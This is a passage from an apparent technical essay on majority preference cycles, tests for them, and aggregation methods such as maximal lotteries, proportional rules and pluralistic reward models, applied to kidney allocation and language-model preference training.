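Suppose a survey of the population with equal shares compares only A with B and B with C, and an analyst fits a single logit to the results. A's fitted score is 0.109 above B's, and B's is 0.109 above C's. These scores reproduce both win probabilities exactly and rank the patients A, B, C. They also imply that A would beat C 55.4% of the time, but A wins only 47.3%.

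A survey that compared only B with C and C with A would give the ranking B, C, A, again with a perfect fit. One that compared only C with A and A with B would give C, A, B. Collecting more answers would make each ranking more precise, but the rankings would still differ.

If the survey covers all three pairs equally often, the three scores are equal. Asking about A–B and B–C even slightly more often than C–A produces the ranking A, B, C. Adaptive surveys risk this because their software may ask about some pairs more often for reasons unrelated to the ranking. The remedy is to ask about all three pairs in at least some triples.

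### Why a normal mixed logit never finds a cycle

A linear mixed logit cannot produce a strict cycle, in which each option beats the next by a majority above one half and the last beats the first, if its coefficient vectors are distributed symmetrically about their mean β̄. By the argument behind the sign estimator, an option with features x then wins the pooled majority against one with features y exactly when β̄·x is greater than β̄·y. In a strict cycle, the first option's value of β̄·x would therefore have to be greater than itself.

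The proof also works for latent majorities, because more than half of people have a positive gap only if the centre of the distribution is positive. It covers every normal distribution, whatever its correlations, as well as independent uniform and symmetric triangular distributions.

The symmetry has to hold for whole coefficient vectors. The general condition in Aouad and colleagues requires only that each option's utility be symmetric about its average, which is not enough to rule out a cycle. In the three-type population with equal shares, each patient's utility is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, which is symmetric about 1, yet the pooled majorities cycle. The gap between A and B is not symmetric, because it is 1 for two types and −2 for the third. For linear utilities, Aouad and colleagues assume symmetry of the whole vector, so their results for that case remain valid.

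If a model with normal coefficients produces a ranking without a cycle, that is therefore no evidence that no cycle exists. A latent class model with two types cannot test for a cycle either, because the larger type decides every latent majority. With three or more types, the model can represent a cycle if it has enough features to produce the necessary rankings.

The raw pair frequencies require no assumption about the mixing distribution, but they give only pooled majorities. In the population with shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the latent majorities form a cycle that would not appear in the pooled frequencies. The 70/30 population has a clear latent majority order, yet its pooled majorities would form a cycle. It is best to check both pooled and latent majorities.

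### The classical majority theorems

Jean-Michel Grandmont proved a more general version of the symmetry result in 1978. He showed that, for families of preferences that include linear utilities, if every plane through some central preference divides the population evenly, majority preferences match that central preference. Symmetrically distributed coefficient vectors satisfy this condition, with the average vector as the centre.

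*On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* (Barbaro and Kurella, 2025) summarises two other theorems about people who each have an ideal point in a space of possible policies and prefer options closer to it. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that when the space has several dimensions, a Condorcet winner requires a kind of radial symmetry, which roughly means that the ideal points can be paired in opposite directions from the winning policy. Richard McKelvey showed in 1979 that without this symmetry, a cycle can extend across the entire set of options.

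Ideal points fit into the linear model if preference depends on squared distance. The squared distance between an option x and an ideal point v is |x|² − 2v·x + |v|². The last term is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which one a person prefers. Utility is then a weighted sum of the original features and one extra feature, |x|², whose coefficient is the same for everyone. If the ideal points are symmetric about a centre, the coefficient vectors are symmetric too, and the majority prefers whichever option is closer to the centre.

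Plott's condition is strict because the winning policy must not lose to any possible policy, including slightly altered versions of itself. A fixed list of patients is easier to rank. If one type makes up more than half of the population, its preferences determine every latent majority, however asymmetric the other types are, as with patients E to H.

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff, in 1988 and 1991, weakened the symmetry condition and raised the threshold for a majority to 64%. For linear utilities, their result holds if the logarithm of the mixing distribution's density is concave, which is true of normal, uniform and exponential distributions but not of the lognormal. Any half-space of coefficients that contains the average vector then contains at least 1/e, or 36.8%, of the people. So if more than 63.2% of people prefer x to y, x must also have higher utility than y at the average vector,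 and as in the proof above, majorities of that size cannot cycle.

The 67% majorities in the three-type population can cycle because separate types have no such density. Cycles can also occur without separate types. Suppose each person's weights on the three features sum to one, and people are spread evenly over all possible combinations of weights. The 55.6% of people whose weight on waiting is below one third prefer A to B. Majorities of the same size prefer B to C and C to A, so the latent majorities cycle while staying within Caplin and Nalebuff's limit. With noisy answers, the pooled majorities are only 50.3%, and a survey would need around 100,000 answers per pair to distinguish them from a tie.

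### Testing for a cycle

If no pair of options ties, an analyst can test whether a majority ranking exists by checking only triples for cycles. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that any longer cycle then contains a cycle of three. For twenty options, the analyst checks 1,140 triples.

One useful statistic is the cycle sum, as defined by Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Writing p(A, B) for the pooled win probability of A over B, it is

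ln[p(A, B)/p(B, A)] + ln[p(B, C)/p(C, B)] + ln[p(C, A)/p(A, C)].

In a single logit model, each of these log-odds is a difference between two scores, so the scores cancel and the sum is zero. In the three-type population with equal shares, the sum is 3 × 0.109 = 0.33. With n independent answers per pair, the standard error of the sum is about 3.5/√n, so 450 answers per pair put the sum two standard errors from zero.

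A non-zero cycle sum shows that a single logit is wrong, but not that the majorities form a cycle. With shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the sum is also 0.33, although the pooled majorities follow the order A, B, C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from a snack experiment. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The cycle sum is 1.53, yet the majorities rank KitKat first, M&M's second and fruit snacks third. A single logit that matched the first two percentages would predict 88% for the third. Si points out that disagreement can explain the pattern if some people always want chocolate, others always want fruit, and most prefer KitKat to M&M's.

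Establishing a cycle requires each of the three majorities to be significantly above one half. In the three-type population, it takes about 1,360 answers per pair to put each majority two standard errors above one half. Requiring all three to be significant is strict enough for a triple chosen in advance, but a search through 1,140 triples needs a correction for multiple tests.

A cycle in the sample is weak evidence on its own. If every pair in the population ties and the survey asks different people about each pair, a quarter of samples will show a cycle among three options. If each respondent ranks all three options instead, and all six rankings are equally common, the chance of a Condorcet winner in a large sample is

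3/4 + (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) = 91.2%,

according to a formula that Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, trace to Guilbaud. The other 8.8% of samples show a cycle, and collecting more respondents does not reduce that figure, because there is no true majority for the sample to converge to.

The size of the majorities provides another check. Any consistent ranking of three options agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle. If people differ but each has consistent utilities, the three win probabilities around a cycle can therefore sum to at most 2, so the weakest majority is at most two thirds. A sum significantly above 2 would mean that disagreement between people cannot fully explain the cycle. Si develops a general test of this kind and finds that disagreement alone explains the departures from a single logit well in two experiments, one on snacks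 and one on the similarity of images.

For a survey that records who gave each answer, a full test could go as follows:

1. Fit latent class models with three or more types, and choose the number of types by how well each model predicts the answers of respondents left out of the fit.
2. Compute the latent and pooled majorities for every pair and look for cycles in each.
3. Resample whole respondents, refit the model, and record how often each kind of cycle appears.
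4. Repeat the test with other plausible population weights, and with some pairs left out.

Suppose the three-type example came from 300 respondents and only the shares were uncertain. With equal estimated shares, the latent cycle would appear in practically every resample and the pooled cycle in about 85%. With estimates of 36%, 32% and 32%, the pooled cycle would appear in about 70%. These percentages measure how stable the finding is, not the probability that the population has a cycle. Si also warns that the standard bootstrap can fail when the true probabilities lie on the boundary of what a model allows, and uses a modified procedure. An exact tie between two alternatives is such a boundary for majority preference.

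A cycle may affect only part of the list. Liu and colleagues prove that without ties, the options divide in exactly one way into ordered groups. Each group is either a single option or a cycle, and every option in a higher group beats every option in a lower one. For example, a fourth patient who beat A, B and C would be a Condorcet winner, and the three-way cycle would affect only the places below. The analyst can then report the order of the groups and say that there is no majority order within a cycle.

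### How often cycles occur

Estimates of how often cycles occur depend heavily on what one assumes to be random. Liu and colleagues drew random divisions of a population among the six possible rankings of three options, and about 6% produced a cycle. *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) derives the exact figure for a large electorate, 1/16. Both treat every division as equally likely, which there is no reason to expect of a real population.

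Liu and colleagues' main theorem shows that the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward functions cannot fully capture human preferences. In their model, a fixed number of labelers, at least three, each draw a ranking at random from the same distribution. They fill the places one by one, as in the Plackett-Luce model, and every response has a positive weight λ between two fixed limits. Dong and colleagues misdescribe the theorem as a result about a growing pool of annotators.

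An example with three labelers who rank 99 equally good responses shows why the cycles occur. The responses split into 33 separate groups of three. Three random rankings of three responses form a cycle 5.6% of the time, so the chance that no group contains a cycle is 0.944³³, or 15%. This chance falls further with each additional group.

But these cycles come from having few labelers. In the model, a randomly drawn labeler ranks response i above response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), the Bradley-Terry formula. The population's majorities therefore follow the order of the weights λ and never cycle. For a fixed list of responses with distinct weights, recruiting more labelers makes the cycles disappear. The theorem shows that a small panel will not produce a consistent majority ranking of a very long list, which is a different problem from disagreement between types of people.

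The same distinction matters for their result on Condorcet winners. They prove that the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls to zero as the list grows, even if one response, the favourite, has a much larger weight than the rest. With three labelers, any response that two of them place above the favourite defeats it, and a long enough list will contain one. With 1,000 labelers and a favourite whose weight is ten times that of its rivals, the chance that a given rival wins a majority is below 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the favourite would almost certainly still win on a list of a billion responses.

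*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (2020) considers a fixed list of alternatives and a growing number of voters, each of whom draws a ranking from one of several permitted distributions. The chance of avoiding a majority cycle is guaranteed to approach zero only if every mixture of those distributions has a majority cycle. Populations with exact ties are an exception. Pittel's *On Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner* (2025) proves that when all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a Condorcet winner approaches zero as the list grows, even if the number of voters grows much faster.

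In *Behavioural social choice*, Regenwetter, Grofman and colleagues report virtually no evidence of majority cycles in survey or ballot data. They argue that the standard simulations' assumption that all rankings are equally likely is a "knife-edge" one, because tiny departures from it change the predictions dramatically. In the earlier *Approval voting, Borda winners, and Condorcet winners* (1998), Regenwetter and Grofman reconstructed possible preferences from seven elections and found consistent majority orders in six.

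Barbaro and Kurella conducted a much larger study, using post-election surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries, with about 1,730 respondents per election. They turned each respondent's ratings of up to nine parties or candidates into a ranking. All 212 parliamentary elections had a Condorcet winner, as did 40 of the 41 presidential elections. The exception was Peru's 2011 election.

They then resampled the respondents 10,000 times for each election. In 198 of the parliamentary elections and 34 of the presidential ones, no resample had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. For the Peruvian presidential election, 73.9% of resamples gave a consistent order, so the cycle was doubtful even before weighting. When they weighted respondents to correct for underrepresented groups, the cycle disappeared from every resample, and Alejandro Toledo was the Condorcet winner in 96.7% of them.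 Weighting had the opposite effect for Croatia's 2007 election, where cycles then appeared in 11.4% of resamples. Adding small random amounts to the ratings, to allow for imprecise answers and break ties, did not change the overall findings.

This is good evidence that cycles are rare in national elections, but it may not carry over to patients or chatbot responses. Barbaro and Kurella suggest that people judge parties on a few political dimensions, or even one, which makes cycles unlikely. They also looked at no more than nine options at a time. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider range of rankings, including Formula 1 races and comparisons of cities. Overall, 86% of the elections in its datasets have a Condorcet winner, and another 8% have an option that never loses but sometimes ties. For the city rankings, the figures are only 37%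 and 28%. Cycles are also more likely in close contests. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) finds that if all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a cycle rises to its highest possible level when every pair is almost tied.

Dong and colleagues argue that in language-model training, the number of visible cycles depends on how finely the reward function distinguishes responses. In the three-type population, a model with identical features for A and C would treat them as one option. B loses to A and beats C by the same margin, so this combined option would tie with B and the cycle would be hidden. Adding a feature that separates A from C would reveal it.

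They split a reward function's excess loss into two parts, where excess loss is the loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled win probabilities. The embedding loss is the information lost by treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost measures how far the win probabilities, given only the features, are from those of the fitted reward function. They tested this on Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (people's rankings of types of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot conversations). On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number.

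The agreement cost can rise even when the majority preferences contain no cycle, because any non-zero cycle sum adds to it. The snack data, for example, have a non-zero cycle sum but a clear majority order. Sampling error also adds to the cost, because frequencies based on few answers never fit a single logit exactly. Dong and colleagues show the region of cycles itself growing, but only on synthetic data into which they had built cyclic preferences.

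Richer features also did not have to increase the total loss. If each larger set of features contains the smaller one, as their theory assumes, a reward function can ignore the additional features, so the lowest loss it can reach on the same comparisons never goes up. Any increase must come from how they fitted or restricted the reward function. Testing whether richer features expose real cycles in these datasets would require counting the triples whose three majorities are all significant and form a cycle.

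## Deciding when no stable ranking exists

A committee may still have to allocate a kidney when its tests have found a cycle, or a ranking that small changes overturn. Most of the examples below use the three-type population with 36% of people in the benefit type, 32% in waiting and 32% in dependants. Its latent majorities prefer A to B (68%), B to C (68%) and C to A (64%).

### Keeping one ranking and stating the ties

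Average utility always produces an order, which here is A, B, C. If the shares came from 300 respondents and nothing else were uncertain, A would stay ahead of B in 69% of redraws, B ahead of C in 69% and A ahead of C in 83%. Anyone who publishes this order should include these percentages, the rule and the normalisation.

A partial order ranks only the pairs whose order is stable across redraws. The analyst sets a threshold, such as the same order in 99% of redraws, and leaves pairs below it unordered. For the earlier patients E to H, average utility gave the order H, G, F, E. G stays ahead of F, and H, G and F all stay ahead of E, in more than 99% of redraws. But H stays ahead of F in only about 95% and ahead of G in 81%. The partial order therefore ranks G above F and F above E, and places H above E but leaves it unordered relative to G and F.

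Pairs that pass a 99% threshold cannot form a cycle among fewer than 100 options, because each redraw gives a consistent ranking, which contradicts at least one step of any cycle. Majority preferences can form a cycle even when all three majorities in it are firm, and the pairs in that cycle then stay unordered.

One could instead look for the ranking that agrees best with the pairwise proportions, a task called the linear ordering problem. Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, note that this problem is computationally hard and often has many equally good solutions with very different orders. For example, when the three types have equal shares, the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B tie.

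A partial order takes little work to produce and ranks one patient above another only when the data support it. However, it doesn't determine who gets the kidney when the leading patients are unranked relative to each other.

### Drawing lots

The committee could pick an option at random using a maximal lottery, against which no rival wins more than half of its comparisons. At least one such lottery always exists. In a cycle of three options, each option's probability is the majority margin between the other two, divided by the sum of the three margins. A margin is the winning share minus the losing share.

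In the example, the margins are 0.36 for A over B, 0.36 for B over C and 0.28 for C over A. The lottery gives A and C a probability of 36% each and B 28%. Against A, it draws B with probability 0.28 and loses by 0.36, and draws C with probability 0.36 and wins by 0.28, so the expected margin is zero. With equal shares, each patient gets a probability of one third. The analyst has to choose between latent and pooled majorities here too, since the pooled ones give A, B and C probabilities of 43%, 13% and 43%.

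A maximal lottery is random only when the majorities conflict. If a Condorcet winner exists, the lottery always selects it, so a minority of 49% can get nothing. Small changes in the shares can still overturn the result. Suppose the benefit type has a share of 49.9% and the other two types split the rest equally. The lottery then selects A or C with about 50% probability each. At 50.1%, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C's probability drops to zero.

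More support can even hurt an option, as Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with a 60% majority, so each option has a one-third chance. If some people move A above B and that majority grows to 70%, A's chance falls to 25% and C's rises to 50%. C gains because it loses only to B, which is now weaker.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes Nash learning from human feedback, the version of maximal lotteries for language models, as a game between two policies. Each policy is a model that responds to the same prompt, and a separate preference model predicts how often people would choose one response over the other. The goal of training is an equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. A penalty keeps both policies close to a reference model;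 without it, the equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy.

A policy can meet that guarantee without varying its answers. If 51% of users prefer one response to every other, the policy always gives that response, so asking again doesn't help. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) instead lets the model offer k answers and the user pick one. It proves that the best guaranteed win rate against a single rival answer is k/(k + 1), which is 67% for two answers and 80% for four.

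To see why, imagine that k + 1 copies of a policy each give an answer, and the copy whose answer the user likes best wins. In a symmetric equilibrium, each copy wins with probability 1/(k + 1), and no policy that replaced one of them would win more often. The remaining k copies therefore beat any rival at least k/(k + 1) of the time. This works for chatbots, where each user can take a different answer, but not when three patients need the same kidney, because only one can receive it.

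A lottery can give two identical patients different results on different days, so people may object that it treats like cases differently. Pásztor and colleagues similarly consider randomness undesirable where users need consistent output. One reply is that identical patients get identical chances. A fixed order would treat them alike by always putting A before C, although 64% of people prefer C. This reply holds only where preferences really conflict. Drawing lots between G and F would discard useful information, because their order by average utility holds in nearly every redraw.

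### Giving each opinion its share

Kim and colleagues want each option's probability to reflect the share of people who like it best. Their method estimates these shares from anonymous pairwise data:

1. For each option, find its lowest win rate against any rival. The share of people who put the option first cannot be higher than this, because those people would choose it in every comparison.
2. Divide each of these upper limits by their sum, and use the results as probabilities.

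In the example, only 36% of people prefer A to C, so at most 36% can have A as their favourite. The limits for B and C are both 32%. The three limits add up to 100%, so they must be the true shares. Kim and colleagues assume that people answer without noise. With noisy answers, the pooled win rates give limits of 49%, 46% and 46%, which would produce nearly equal probabilities whatever the true shares were. An analyst who has fitted a mixed logit can avoid this problem by counting the favourites of simulated people.

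The method guarantees each option at least its true share divided by the sum of the limits. It also prevents a group with a share w of the population from raising its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting, though this bound is still 65% for a group of 30%.

Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can be proportional in this sense and always choose the Condorcet winner. If 60% of people prefer one of two options, a proportional rule gives the other option some chance of being chosen, but a rule that always chooses the Condorcet winner gives it none. Their method therefore has a setting that shifts probability towards options with higher limits.

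In a test using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the fully proportional version beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, and the probability it gave each film was at least 49% of that film's share of first-place rankings. The most majoritarian version won 78% of the time and Nash learning won 77%, but both gave some people's favourites no chance. Results for language models were less clear. On one set of prompts, where users differed in expertise, the proportionality score was 0.143 for the new method and 0.132 for ordinary DPO.

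A proportional rule can select an option that most people rank last. If 30% of people rank an option first and everyone else ranks it last, the rule can still select it 30% of the time. It can even select an option that nobody ranks first. Suppose half the population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair splits evenly, so the rule selects B with probability one third.

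Defenders can reply that the method never selects an option if everyone prefers the same alternative to it. One can also exclude options that lose to a rival by a large majority, say 80%, before computing the probabilities. But someone has to choose that threshold, and a low one would bring back majority rule.

### Sampling preferences in a kidney exchange

Freedman applied a similar idea to kidney exchange, in which patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, and several sets often tie. In their earlier study, Freedman and colleagues used one fixed set of patient scores only to break these ties, because they had not asked survey respondents whether they would save two patients of one kind or three of another.

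Freedman replaced the fixed scores with the mixed logit fitted to that survey, with normally distributed weights. Whenever a pair enters the exchange, the program draws one vector of weights from the mixing distribution and uses it to score every patient who could receive a kidney from that pair's donor. The vector represents the preferences of a random member of the surveyed population, not the donor's.

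Freedman simulated five years of daily matching 50 times for each of three versions. The outcome measure was the recipient's rank, from 1 to 8, in the order implied by the sampled vector.

| Weights | Median of the average rank |
|---|---|
| Sampled from the distribution | 3.24 |
| Fixed scores | 3.66 |
| Equal for everyone | 4.06 |

All three versions matched about 62% of patients, so sampling did not reduce the number of transplants. Young, healthy light drinkers almost always got a kidney under the fixed scores, while sampling favoured them less strongly.

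The improvement in rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because the program evaluated each donation with the same vector it had used to choose that donation. If a new random respondent judged each donation, every type of patient would have a fixed average rank, and the best way to choose among equally large sets of swaps on a given day would be to use those averages every time. The argument that minority opinions should decide some cases supports sampling better. Sampling resembles picking one person at random to decide, which Feffer and colleagues discuss, but it spreads the power to decide over many draws.

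### Publishing several rankings

A cycle can disappear when an analyst uses several rankings instead of one. In the mixture linear ordering problem, which Aledo and colleagues introduced, the analyst chooses a small number of rankings and a weight for each, so that the weighted share of rankings placing one option above another is as close as possible to the observed proportion. In a cycle among three equally common types, the best single ranking is off by an average of 44 percentage points per pair, while three rankings reproduce the proportions exactly.

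Aledo and colleagues tried this on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, using only the pairwise proportions. The fit, measured as 100% minus the average error per pair, rose from 65.8% with one ranking to 90.6% with two and 97.3% with four. The four rankings had weights of 41%, 31%, 18% and 11%. The third put fatty tuna last, although the first two put it at the top.

As with latent classes, the weights may not correspond to real groups, and extra rankings may only fit noise. In an artificial population with two equal groups, allowing four rankings split the groups into shares of 40%, 39%, 11% and 10%. The exact method can also be slow. With 12 options and four rankings, it often failed to finish within four hours, while an approximate method found solutions that were as good or nearly as good in about two minutes or less.

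In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) do something similar for language models. They train several reward functions and weight them so that, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of functions preferring the first matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They need several annotators per pair but don't need to know who gave which answer.

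A few functions can be enough. If each function could copy the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator, k functions would give an expected squared error of at most 1/(4k) for any pair, so 25 functions would keep the typical error within 10 percentage points. Finding a perfect set is computationally hard even for a single prompt, so Halpern and colleagues add functions one at a time, training each on the remaining errors.

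On four datasets, two to four reward functions matched the annotators' shares better than any single reward function could if it were treated as predicting a 100/0 split for the majority's choice. This comparison favors the method, because a single logit can predict a 60/40 split by giving the two responses similar scores.

Extreme functions might produce responses that most people would reject. Halpern and colleagues prove that one can remove outliers with limited damage to the match, but the guarantee is weak when people disagree a lot. If even the best function disagrees with a random annotator on a quarter of pairs, the theorem gives no useful guarantee for removing functions unless they disagree on more than half of pairs. At a cut-off of three quarters, it guarantees only that the typical error grows by no more than 50 percentage points.

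A chatbot developer can often use several rankings without choosing one. Halpern and colleagues suggest showing several responses, letting users choose the model that suits them, or picking a model at random for each request. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, describe a small portfolio of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for each of many aggregation rules, so people can compare actual policies before committing to a rule. But when there is a single kidney to allocate, publishing several rankings only postpones the decision, because somebody still has to choose who receives it.

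### Letting one party respond

In Stackelberg learning, a leader policy answers first, and a follower policy then tries to improve on that answer. In the example, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A and to C with B. Given these replies, the leader picks A, the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A gets 36% of the vote in its loss to C, while B and C each get only 32% in their defeats. Unlike Nash learning, this gives a definite first answer. Kim and colleagues' method also chooses A at its most majoritarian setting.

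The follower is useful when a user can ask for another answer. With three equal types, two independent draws from the maximal lottery include a given user's favourite 56% of the time, and three draws include it 70% of the time. If the follower produces each new answer instead, two answers include the favourite 67% of the time and three always include it, because the answers go around the cycle without repeating.

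Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model to play both roles, using the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" for the follower. A preference model judged the results. The leader did about as well as a model trained with Nash learning, and the follower beat that model 59% of the time. Some of the gain may come from having a second attempt, but training for the task also seems to help, since the Nash-trained model's revisions of its own answers beat the originals only 49% of the time. In a larger model, the follower was less accurate than the leader at following precise instructions (62% compared with 72%).

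The method doesn't settle an allocation, because every patient in a cycle loses to another. If a committee allowed replies, it would have to fix the number of rounds, and whoever spoke last would decide the allocation.

### Protecting groups

A single lottery for everyone can serve the population well on average and still harm some groups. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (October 2026), Brodkey, Tamez and Roth let different users get different lotteries. The algorithm keeps a lottery for each group, and a user who belongs to several groups gets a weighted average of those groups' lotteries. Each user makes one comparison, after which the algorithm updates the lottery of every group the user belongs to.

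With enough data, each group's average utility is within a fixed factor of what the best single lottery for that group would give. This factor equals the lower bound on distortion that Gölz and colleagues proved for whole populations. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite, and the rules allow the algorithm to choose it every time, the factor approaches 1. The number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but small groups still require large samples.

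Brodkey and colleagues tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by traits such as age and coffee expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person. The distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning and 1.12 for choosing a coffee with equal probabilities. Compared with equal probabilities, Nash learning raised average utility for the population but lowered it for several groups. The researchers chose the groups by judgement after seeing some of the data, so the improvement might not be the same size for other groups.

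The developer must know each user's groups both during training and afterwards. More importantly, the method works by giving people different things, whereas patients on a shared waiting list need a common order. For a waiting list, the approach is more useful as a check, because the analyst can compute how much each group of respondents loses under a proposed ranking compared with its favorite ranking.

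### One kidney, and a kidney every day

Suppose a committee has one kidney and must use the survey of 300 people to choose between patients A, B and C. The table shows each patient's chance of receiving the kidney under the methods that give an immediate answer, calculated from latent preferences.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average utility | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Stackelberg leader | 100% | 0% | 0% |
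| Maximal lottery | 36% | 28% | 36% |
| Population-proportional | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Equal chances | 33% | 33% | 33% |

A stays ahead of B in average utility in only 69% of the redraws. Giving A the kidney would be easy to defend if that lead had survived the redraws under every reasonable normalisation. Giving the committee several rankings would not help it decide, and there is no second round for whoever is ranked second.

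Drawing lots with equal chances is the best choice here. The maximal lottery gives B only a 28% chance, but that figure has a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the data hardly justify treating B differently. Equal chances are also hard to beat, since the strongest alternative, always choosing A, would win only 51.3% of comparisons against them. The committee should announce the chances before the draw. If a fourth patient beat all three by firm majorities, that patient should get the kidney without a draw.

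Suppose a hospital makes this choice every day, and patients like A, B and C keep arriving. A fixed order could leave patients like C waiting indefinitely, even though a majority prefers them to patients like A. It would be better to draw one of the three types each day, with probabilities of 36%, 32% and 32%, and rank the patients by that type's preferences. Patients like A would come first on about 131 days a year, and patients like B and C on about 117 each, so a patient who was passed over one day could still come first the next.

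The daily draw follows the proportional shares so that each type decides a fair number of cases, which a single draw cannot achieve. Every day's ranking respects unanimous preferences because it is the ranking of an actual type. A fixed rotation of nine, eight and eight days would give the same shares without relying on chance, but hospitals could time registrations to suit it. In an exchange, the draw should only choose among sets of swaps that help equally many patients, as in Freedman's study. The hospital should rule out in advance any outcome that a large majority rejects, and repeat the survey periodically in case the shares have changed.
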